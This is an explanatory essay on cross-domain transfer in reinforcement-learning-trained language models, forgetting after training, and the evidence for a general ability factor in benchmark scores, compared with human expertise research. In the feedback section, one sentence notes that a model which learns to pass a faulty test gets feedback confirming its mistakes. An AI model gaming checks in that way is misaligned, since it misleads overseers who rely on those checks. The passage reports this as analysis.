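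One likely reason is that the models started at different stages. Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions and hold conversations, while the Qwen model had only been pretrained. If much of the transfer consists of learning to work carefully and answer clearly, Gemma had less left to learn. Gemma also improved much less at mathematics, so it had less improvement to transfer.

Cheng and colleagues suggest a more general explanation. They divide a model's work on a problem into choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Training makes the strategies that work on the training problems more common, and this preference spreads to other problems that look similar to the model. For a single training problem, the rule is:

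new share of a strategy ∝ old share × (growth in training)^c

Here c measures how much the new problem resembles the training problem. Suppose the model has two strategies, calculating and recalling facts, and uses each half the time. Training on mathematics raises calculating to 90% and cuts recalling to 10%, so their growth factors are 1.8 and 0.2. On a new problem, recalling falls to 10% if c is 1, falls to 25% if c is 0.5, and stays at 50% if c is 0.

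The model improves if the new problem needs calculation but gets worse if it needs recall, even though it has forgotten no facts. Similarity between two domains is therefore not enough for positive transfer, because the strategy the model carries over must also suit the new problem.

The theory simplifies by assuming a fixed list of strategies, and the experiments are consistent with it but are only a weak test of it. But it explains how the same training can help one model and harm another.

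### Forgetting

Every kind of training in these experiments made some models worse at something. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on mathematics by reinforcement learning, and both then did worse on two tests of refusing harmful requests. Qwen's score on one test fell from 74.0% to 66.3%.

Imitation training usually did far more damage. Gemma's score on a test of reading and conversation fell from 52.3% to 1.6%, and both models scored 0.0% on a science test and on a test of spotting made-up claims. A score of exactly zero suggests that a model has stopped answering in the expected format, perhaps because it has learned to write very long solutions. The imitation-trained Qwen model could clearly still answer some science questions, because its score on GPQA rose from 42.4% to 56.1%.

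In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the damage in more detail by separately testing calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and catching errors. Reinforcement learning left models with a fairly balanced set of these skills. Imitation training greatly improved one or two of them but pushed others, such as simulation, below their starting level. The two methods changed a similar share of the models' weights, so that doesn't explain the difference.

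One possible reason, based on the strategy theory, is that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works, including those the model already preferred, whereas imitation strengthens only the strategies the teacher used. This would also explain why Gemma's performance declined more than Qwen's, since the teacher was a Qwen model.

Forgetting makes it harder to train a system in one domain after another, as Birch's developer did. Mixed training reduces forgetting, but a developer then has to keep training the system on old skills while adding new ones.

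### Drawing out what pretraining put there

The leading interpretation of these results is that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model acquired in pretraining. On this view, the model could already solve a problem occasionally, and training makes it do so reliably. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews the evidence for and against this interpretation.

The main evidence comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

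pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts will usually fail if it gets only one, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Qu describes a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues, who found that trained models did much better than their untrained versions when each had one attempt, but often lost this advantage when each had many attempts.

Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. Training raised Qwen's success rate with one attempt per problem from 15.7% to 33.5%. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model solved 90.0% of the problems and the trained one only 83.3%. Training had made the model more reliable on many problems but unable to solve a few that it could solve before.

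Lucky guesses make this evidence weaker than it looks. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of answering a given question correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Other findings support this. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly changed how likely the model was to use words such as "But" and "So", which connect steps in an argument. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on only 1,000 requests produced most of the gains in mathematics and coding. That seems too few to teach a model much mathematics, but it might be enough to change how the model uses what it has already learned.

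If this view is right, training in any domain should help most in domains that the pretraining text covered well, because the model has the most knowledge to draw out there. Yang, Wang and colleagues explain their results this way. They suppose that Qwen's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, somewhat less science, and few logic problems or puzzles of the kind they used. This fits the table, but it is a guess, because they didn't measure what the data contained.

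In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled the pretraining by training small models only on records of human chess games. They then trained the models on chess puzzles by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. Models that had become better at predicting human moves in pretraining were better at puzzles after reinforcement learning, and models with longer pretraining also improved faster. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. These experiments support the claim that reinforcement learning depends on pretraining, but they can't show how far its effects spread to other domains because each experiment stayed within one.

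This view fits neither Ash nor Cedar perfectly. Training Cedar on mathematics might well make it better at contract law, because people have written a huge amount about contracts. It would help less with making sense of a cluttered room, because people rarely describe such rooms in the detail a robot would need.

### Evidence that training adds something new

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine skills that it has only used separately. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions. One function, f, might reverse a word, and another, g, might double each letter, but the models never saw f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught them to apply one function to the result of another, and this ability carried over to new settings.

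Training in one domain can also increase the number of problems a model solves in another when it gets many attempts. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Mathematics training raised the share of problems it solved from 34% to 51%, and adding some coding problems to the training raised it to 67%. These gains are impressive because neither kind of training involved the puzzle.

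But even this might come from drawing out an existing ability. If a model finds a strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 10% chance of finding it in 1,024. If training raises that rate to once in 100, the model is almost certain to find it in 1,024 attempts, and the ability will seem new even though the model already had it.

Cheng and colleagues also compared how Qwen solved 240 problems before and after training. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a method that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained one. For example, on one coding problem the untrained model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model usually ran a faster search through a sorted list. But 16 attempts is a small sample. A method that the untrained model used 1% of the time would be missing from 85% of such samples.

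Shen and colleagues found mixed results in chess models. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that a model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the model to make correct moves it had almost never made before, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

Qu argues that the answer depends on what the model can do before training. If it sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, training may teach it to do so. If it lacks some of the skills, it needs other training first.

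Qu tested whether three small models could learn to combine skills they already had through reinforcement learning. Models that could reliably carry out each step still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training, because they received no rewards. Giving them a modest number of worked examples of the combination fixed this, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

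So the disagreement is partly about degree. A model can in some sense already produce a solution that would appear once in a trillion attempts, but no developer could find that solution by trial and error. For forecasting, whether practical training can improve a model in a domain matters more than whether the resulting ability counts as new.

### Near and far for a model

Mathematics and programming share some ways of thinking but are fairly different subjects to a person. They may be closer for a model. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a program's output. One example program adds up the numbers from 0 to 999 and doubles the result, so the model has to keep track of a running total and arrive at 999,000. Without training on mathematics as such, the models improved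 by an average of 5.3 points on mathematics tests. Following such a program is very much like doing a calculation, so the improvement is unsurprising and counts as near transfer under the common-elements theory.

Adding code to a model's training can improve its mathematics more than further training on mathematics alone. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's 48,000 mathematics problems and kept the number of training steps the same. Qwen scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% without the code. The size of the effect is uncertain because this was only one training run.

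Transfer from mathematics to programming seems to depend on the kind of programming. Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training produced large gains on short programs, but so did chat training. On the harder contest problems, mathematics training raised Qwen's score by 2.6 points and lowered Gemma's by 3.4. Adding the coding problems to the training raised Qwen's score by a further 6.6 points. So mathematics is probably close to tracing or writing a simple program, and rather further from designing a clever algorithm.

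Brain training has no measurable far-transfer effect in people, while some of these models gained more than 20 points in a domain they hadn't practised. But the people and the models started in very different states. A model fresh from pretraining is a bit like someone who has read a whole library but never sat an exam, so almost any exam practice would help with the next exam, whatever the subject. The people in the trials had already had that kind of practice at school.

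A fairer comparison would use models that also had such practice, and Gemma is closer to this. Mathematics training raised its score on the test of reading and conversation by 26.3 points and on using software tools by 9.3, but lowered its scores on ten of the 14 tests outside mathematics, compared with only six for Qwen. This suggests that transfer becomes less reliable once a model has learned the basics, although one model is weak evidence.

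### What is known about frontier models

The most advanced models have had much more training than Gemma, so Qwen's large gains may predict theirs poorly. Most of the experiments used models with between 1 and 14 billion weights and fairly short training runs. A larger model might have more abilities for training to draw out, or it might have less to gain if earlier training had already drawn out most of them.

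Leading developers could run the same experiments on their own models, but they publish little about training. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026. Its report, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, attributes them to an "internal frontier model" and estimates the computing power used for each result, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the model or report whether the training affected other skills. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning.

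There is better evidence that the models behind such results are general-purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying an earlier set of results came from a version of Astra, "our next major model". In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, members of the team that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad say they used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks, without formal proof software.

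Hill goes further in *OpenAI cracked an 80-year math problem without a math-specialized model*, writing that the model behind a 2026 result in geometry "wasn't trained to do mathematics". That is probably an overstatement, because mathematics was one of the first domains in which developers bought training data and is still a standard subject for reinforcement learning.

A general-purpose model may excel at mathematics because of transfer from other domains, because its developer trained it on a vast number of mathematics problems, or for both reasons. Its success shows that one network can combine exceptional mathematical skill with many other skills, as even Birch could. To find out how much transfer contributed, a developer would have to take a model that was already good at law and medicine, train it on mathematics alone, and publish its scores in all three fields from before and after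 that training.

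## Do test scores show one general ability or several?

Outsiders can't run training experiments on the leading models, as they can on small ones, but they do have many benchmark scores for them. Several researchers have searched those scores for the pattern that led psychologists to propose g. They found that the pattern is stronger in the models than in people, but its cause is much less clear.

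### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis is a simple way to look for such a pattern. It replaces many test scores with a few weighted sums that preserve as much as possible of the differences between test-takers. For example, if 100 models take tests of mathematics, law and coding, it can replace each model's three scores with one or two weighted sums.

1. For each test, subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation. Each test now has a variance of 1, so the three have a total variance of 3.
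2. Find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise anyone could increase the variance just by choosing bigger weights.
3. This sum is the first principal component. Divide its variance by 3 to get its share of the total.
4. The second component is the sum with the most variance among those that don't correlate with the first, and so on.

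If every pair of tests correlates at r, the best weights are equal, and the first component has a variance of 1 + 2r:

share = (1 + 2r) / 3

With correlations of 0.8, the share is 2.6 / 3, or 87%. With correlations of 0.4, it is 1.8 / 3, or 60%. With no correlation it is still 33%, because the largest of three components must account for at least a third of the variance. For k tests the formula is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k, so twelve tests that correlate at 0.4 give only 45%. The share will therefore be larger in a study with few tests than in one with many, even if the correlations are the same.

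Factor analysis, a related method that is more common in this research, counts only the variance the tests share. It gives 80% instead of 87% in the first example and 40% instead of 60% in the second. Researchers often quote the two kinds of figure side by side, although they measure different things.

Neither method can identify what the tests have in common. For example, three AI companies could have budgets of $1 billion, $2 billion and $3 billion. In a deep world, where performance on every task depends on one ability, each company spends its whole budget on general training, and their models score 30, 60 and 90 respectively on all three tests. In a contingent world, where abilities are separate, each company divides its budget equally between a mathematics team, a law team and a coding team, and the models get the same scores.

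Real scores don't match this perfectly. To get correlations of 0.8, add some luck that differs from test to test:

score = √0.8 × X + √0.2 × luck on this test

X and luck both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between any two tests is √0.8 × √0.8, or 0.8, whether X is a model's general ability (the deep world) or its developer's budget (the contingent world). Scores would differ between the two worlds only if somebody changed one thing at a time. If the richest company closed its law team, its law score would stop rising in the contingent world but not in the deep one.

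### One large component

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The twelve tests covered areas such as arithmetic, history, medicine and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

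Part of the difference comes from the tests. People get tired, so their tests are short and their scores include more chance variation, which lowers correlations. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also fairly similar, since none measured spatial ability. But people's scores on the verbal parts of a standard IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so this similarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

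Models also vary in ways that people don't, including size. The largest of the 591 models had 238 billion weights, while others were very small, and larger models tended to score higher on the general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found a similar factor in 19 reasoning tasks and argued that it was largely a proxy for size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model that took size into account and put the scores on a logistic scale, on which a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. This produced three factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, instead of one that explained 72%.

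The general factor split because of the change of scale, so the split is not good evidence that the factor was mostly size. When Kearns used the logistic scale without adjusting for size, the three factors came out almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The number of abilities a researcher finds can therefore depend on how they score the tests. A more direct check, removing the effect of size from each task's scores, lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which suggests that size explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

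Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The number found also depends on the rule for deciding which components to keep. One common rule, parallel analysis, generates random data with the same number of models and tests and keeps only the components larger than those in the random data.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI relies on the general pattern to rank models that were tested on different sets of benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. If model A was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B on benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links them. The index gives each model one number, which an S-shaped curve for each benchmark converts into an expected score. The curves for easy benchmarks rise at lower model numbers than the curves for hard ones. A model needs results on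 at least four benchmarks to receive an index value.

A single number summarizes a model's benchmark scores fairly well because models that do better on one benchmark mostly do better on others. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. If mathematics and coding were separate abilities that developers improved independently, the correlation between categories should be far lower than the correlation within them.

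But the comparison includes models from very different years. One benchmark has results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Epoch AI warns that this range of years inflates correlations and that some pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common.

When Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to its data, the first component accounted for about half the variance. All the benchmarks had positive and fairly similar weights in it. That share is lower than in other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks ranged from research mathematics to the computer game Factorio. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models.

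The second component gave positive weight to using a computer and doing office tasks, and negative weight to understanding videos and solving very hard mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". In a parallel analysis, which compares components with those found in random data, Claudiness was borderline, and the remaining components looked like noise.

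Later models kept some of this profile. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general index with its indices for the two subjects. Claude models still did better at software engineering than their general index predicted. In mathematics, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index, whereas earlier models had been further below it. The subject indices can't show which subject is improving faster because the method scales them all to the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

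### A study that set its pass marks in advance

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, wrote down four hypotheses and a pass mark for each before the analysis, because researchers can otherwise change the tests, scales and rules until they get the number of factors they expected. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026, where 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitated paid work such as professional writing or serving a bank's customers.

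The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, as much as 9.5 separate tests would contribute. In random data, the largest component would rarely account for more than 1.8 tests' worth.

| Hypothesis | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | Passed, with 74.5% |
| The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | Passed, with about 50% |
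| Removing the effect of date shrinks the factor | A fall of at least 15 points | Failed, with a fall of 14.9 |
| Economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Parallel analysis retains such a factor | Failed |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | A gain clearly above zero | Passed with the best-fitting methods |

The second and third rows are two parts of one hypothesis. The failure by a tenth of a point means little, because the uncertainty ranged from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu counted each model once rather than once per setting, the fall was 24 points. Release date probably explains much of the general factor, but the data can't show how much.

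The last two results seem to conflict. For the second, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Three factors also predicted the non-economic benchmarks better than an average did, so the extra information wasn't specific to paid work.

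The two methods can disagree because parallel analysis is demanding in a small sample. With only 96 rows of data, a second component had to explain as much variation as about 1.6 tests to be kept, and the one in the data explained only as much as 0.9. A modest second ability could easily exist and be missed. Finding only one factor therefore shows that one factor is large, but doesn't rule out others.

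### The rise and fall of G

If developers have begun to specialise, the general component should be shrinking. Krakauer (2026) looked for this decline in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using the scores of 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025, divided into four periods. The main comparison used general knowledge questions, school word problems, competition mathematics and short programming tasks.

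| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In the second period, the leading companies all used much the same approach, with larger networks and more data, so their models improved at everything together. The fourth period began with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer thinks that the first component fell because companies had started to specialise, and that a second component was emerging, which separated models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a wide range of facts.

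Four models are too few to establish this, because some scores in such a small group will line up by chance. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average. The observed 64% is therefore very weak evidence of how much general ability remained. Krakauer acknowledges that the usual significance test can't be run on four models and four tests, and calls the second component a descriptive observation.

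The fall between the second and third periods is based on slightly more data. When a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science, is included, the figure fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer considers this fall real because each period is short, so the models' release dates can't account for much of it. But seven models are very few, and the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. When most models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences are small and depend more on chance, so correlations fall even if the underlying abilities haven't changed. Parallel analysis found only one significant component in each period.

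Krakauer also removed the trend over time from the scores of all 19 models that had taken the five tests. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of tests still correlated positively. This agrees with Zhu's result in one respect, since a large general component remains after adjusting for date. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date also tends to be unusually good at coding.

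Krakauer's argument that models gain some skills at the expense of others is weaker. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the component produces negative correlations automatically. All five tests had nearly equal weights in it, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one test must be below zero on others. With five tests, this gives an average correlation of about −0.25 even if there is no trade-off between skills, which is almost exactly the average Krakauer found.

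### Why the pattern doesn't make models like people

The positive manifold in both people and models can't support the conclusion that models have something like human intelligence, because correlations don't depend on how high the scores are. Adding 50 points to everyone's score on a test leaves all its correlations unchanged. Here are invented scores for three models and three people.

| Test-taker | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
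|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 25 |
| Model 3 | 100 | 40 |
| Person 1 | 5 | 80 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 85 |
| Person 3 | 15 | 90 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the models and among the people, so the first component accounts for 100% of the variance in each group. Yet the best model scores only half as high on puzzles as the worst person, and every person scores far below the models in mathematics. When all six are analysed together, the correlation is −0.68. One dimension is enough to describe the differences within each group, but comparing the groups requires two. Models can therefore have a sharply jagged profile relative to people even when there is a perfect general factor within each group.

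People's scores and models' scores also vary for different reasons. Human g describes differences between members of one species, but models are not a natural population in this sense. As Krakauer points out, developers build each model to beat the last, train models on overlapping text, and know which benchmarks will be used to test them.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found both a general factor in models' scores and differences between models and people. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models and eleven people tests that psychologists use to study thinking. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one.

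People found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened. They scored 0.88 out of 1 on the difficult picture version, and nearly 1 on all versions when they had a written record of their moves. The models always had the full record, but several still scored close to zero on the difficult picture version because they struggled to work out what the record implied. OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 on one version when a text description accompanied the picture, although the text added no information.

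Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the same versions of the tests were hard for both models and people. For GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, agreement with people was about as close as agreement between one person and another. For the other eight models, it was near zero or negative, even though those models fit neatly on the general scale. All the models were from 2025, and newer ones may well be better with pictures.

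### People and models on the same four scales

An analysis from September 2026 deals with this problem by including people as test-takers. The researchers first tried to place people and models on a single scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index. This failed because, as in the table of invented scores, a single ranking can't put people both above and below the same models. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles but are close to guessing on graduate-level science questions, and many models are the reverse.

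Instead, the researchers gave each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, that specify how much it depends on each ability, and a difficulty, d:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and c is the score expected from guessing. On a test with four options per question, c is 0.25. A test-taker whose weighted abilities add up to the difficulty is halfway up the curve and should score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 63%. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

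A computer then searches for the abilities, weights and difficulties that best explain the known scores. It produces many plausible sets of values, and their spread shows how uncertain each estimate is. The nine human groups, two of which are high-school students, range from average people through "skilled generalists", such as people with a PhD in another subject, to domain experts, committees of experts and top performers.

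The researchers named each of the four scales based on which benchmarks depended most on it. The table shows the main solution, with leading models as of the end of August 2026.

| Scale | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average people and close to skilled generalists, but below experts | Level with domain experts by spring 2027 and past top performers by mid-2028 |
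| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, research mathematics | Above all nine groups | Already ahead |
| Agentic capabilities | Long computer tasks, software repair, freelance work | Just reaching skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question-answering | General knowledge, reading and common sense | Below people on paper | None |

The human lead on the last scale isn't a real finding, because nobody had run its main benchmarks on any model newer than mid-2024, and older models already scored about 90% on most of them. The models' lead in science also needs careful interpretation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 81% on questions in their own field and the best model scored 95%. But the science scale put every model since 2023 ahead of every human group. Models in 2023 were clearly not better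 scientists than committees of experts, and the researchers conclude that the scale mostly rewards remembering facts from a whole field.

The researchers made the forecasts by measuring how fast the best score on each scale had risen over a year and a half and extending the line, which assumes that progress continues at the same speed. The puzzle forecast may already be too slow, since models released after August did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games than earlier models. The 95% confidence ranges for the forecast dates span several years.

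The larger difficulty is that most of the data is missing. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six. The estimate for average people on one of the visual tests comes from three volunteers. With so many gaps, very different sets of four abilities explained the scores equally well, and repeated runs of the method disagreed about what the scales were. The researchers added two assumptions to make the runs agree:

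- **Human groups.** Domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at all four abilities, and committees are at least as good as their members.
- **Model families.** Each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before, unless the scores indicate otherwise.

The second assumption seems mild, but it contributes somewhat to the upward trends that the forecasts extend. The first is a bigger problem here because it rules out the pattern that research on human expertise found. There is no particular reason to expect a cardiologist to be good at visual puzzles. The "domain expert" is also a composite of different people. Biologists supply the biology scores, chemists the chemistry scores, and a mathematics olympiad medallist one of the mathematics scores. A model that scores below this composite on some scale might still be better than almost any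 real person at most of what the scale covers.

Even with both assumptions, the method found two solutions. Six of the ten runs produced the table above. The other four used the same scales and fit the scores just as well, but placed the human groups much lower on agentic capabilities and higher on fluid intelligence. In that solution, models were about to overtake every group at agentic work but were still behind the average person at puzzles. When the researchers tried three scales instead of four, the runs again produced different solutions. The results are good evidence that one scale is too few for comparing people with models, but poor evidence that there are exactly four abilities or that these are the right ones.

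### What each position can claim

People who expect AI to stay sharply uneven can point to the four-scale comparison, in which models led every human group in one area and trailed experts in another. The small second components are weak evidence for their view, because a profile can be very jagged with only one component. The comparison also covers only one month. If its forecasts are roughly right, the gap in puzzles will close within two years, and any lasting gap would have to be in something these benchmarks don't measure.

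The large first component in benchmark scores, which remains after adjusting for model size and release date, supports the view that AI will surpass humans at nearly everything. But benchmarks mostly measure skills that developers also train for, and scores on those skills would rise together whether models had one general ability or several.

The third position, that developers must pay for each skill, explains the first component just as easily, as the example of the three budgets showed. Claudiness fits this position slightly better than the second, because Claude's mathematics shouldn't have lagged if practice at coding improved everything equally. A stronger test would need more companies with known and very different priorities. If the skills they neglected kept pace with the skills they paid for, the general component would probably reflect a real ability and not just spending.

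## Where AI is ahead of people, where it is behind, and whether feedback explains it

If developers have to pay to train AI in each skill separately, AI should improve first at valuable tasks whose results they can check. Psychologists who study human experts reached the related conclusion much earlier that decades of practice produce real skill in some professions but mainly confidence in others. The difference depends largely on whether people find out when they are wrong.

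### Where people can become experts

By about 1990, some studies of expert judgement had found that experts were accurate and consistent, while others had found that they did little better than novices. James Shanteau suggested in *Competence in Experts* (1992) that the studies disagreed because they covered different professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, chess masters, test pilots and accountants mostly performed well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly performed badly. Nurses and physicians did well at some parts of their work and badly at others.

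Shanteau traced the difference to the tasks. A grain inspector grades thousands of similar samples, and a laboratory test can settle a disagreement. A parole officer has to predict what a person will do. Every case is different, and the outcome may take years to appear. The officer also never learns how the people who stayed in prison would have behaved if released.

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people who judged well, like the fire lieutenant who ordered everyone out of the burning kitchen in time. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the domain has high validity, meaning stable links between cues and outcomes, and the expert has practised for a long time with quick and clear feedback.

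An environment can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker players can't know the next card, but the odds are stable, so good players win over time. The conditions may also hold for only part of a job. An auditor can be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices and poor at noticing signs of fraud.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues, without handwashing in between, and so spread the disease and made the predictions come true.

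A 2014 meta-analysis by Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of deliberate practice, meaning structured activity that people do to improve. Practice accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. (A correction in 2018 changed these figures only slightly.) Practice accounted for 24% of the differences in predictable activities like running, but 4% in unpredictable ones like handling an emergency in an aircraft.

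This is roughly what Kahneman and Klein would expect, but the figure for professions probably understates the effect of practice. Researchers can measure a chess player's strength far more accurately than a manager's, and noisy measurements hide real effects. Even in games, practice explained only about a quarter of the differences between players.

### What this predicts for machines

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on feedback even more heavily than human practice does, because the algorithm learns only from differences between the scores of a model's attempts. Suppose a skill takes a million graded attempts to learn. Grading costs $10,000 if a program can check each attempt for a cent, but $50 million if an expert has to read each one for $50. So AI should be strongest where checks are cheap and hard to fool. Much like the physician with unwashed hands, a model that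 has learned to pass a faulty test gets feedback that confirms its mistakes.

However, people also tend to perform poorly where feedback is poor, so a machine may beat them without being good at the task. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Kahneman and Klein accept that formulas often win in low-validity domains, because they use weak cues consistently. A formula that predicts reoffending from age and past convictions will often be wrong, but it weighs those two facts the same way in every case.

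People should therefore keep their largest lead where they get good feedback that developers can't cheaply copy. A carpenter feels at once whether a joint fits, and a comedian hears whether the audience laughs. Developers can't run a million trials of either for a cent each. This would help explain why people are still better than AI at working with their hands.

### Consultants with GPT-4

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had OpenAI's GPT-4. One set of 18 tasks was about launching a new shoe, and included thinking up ideas and writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher.

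In another task, consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the best prospects. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, and the spreadsheets alone were misleading. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had training in how to use it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues picked the brand task because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so the result can't show how common such tasks were. But GPT-4 did well at creative work that only people could grade and badly at a question with one correct answer, which is the reverse of what the feedback theory predicts.

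This is probably because training against verifiable rewards had hardly begun. GPT-4 owed most of its skill to pretraining, and the web probably contains many more press releases than worked examples in which an interview contradicts a spreadsheet. The theory should fit later models better, because their developers have relied much more on verifiable rewards.

### Mathematics and physics

As of late 2026, mathematics fits the theory best. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can give a model or its developer reliable feedback with little effort.

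In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which a computer can find by searching, made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI's strength is not mainly in finding counterexamples.

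According to OpenAI's October release, its model attempted about 4,000 open problems and solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They put the computing cost, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000 per result. Failing at the other 3,600 or so doesn't put the model behind people, since people hadn't solved those problems either.

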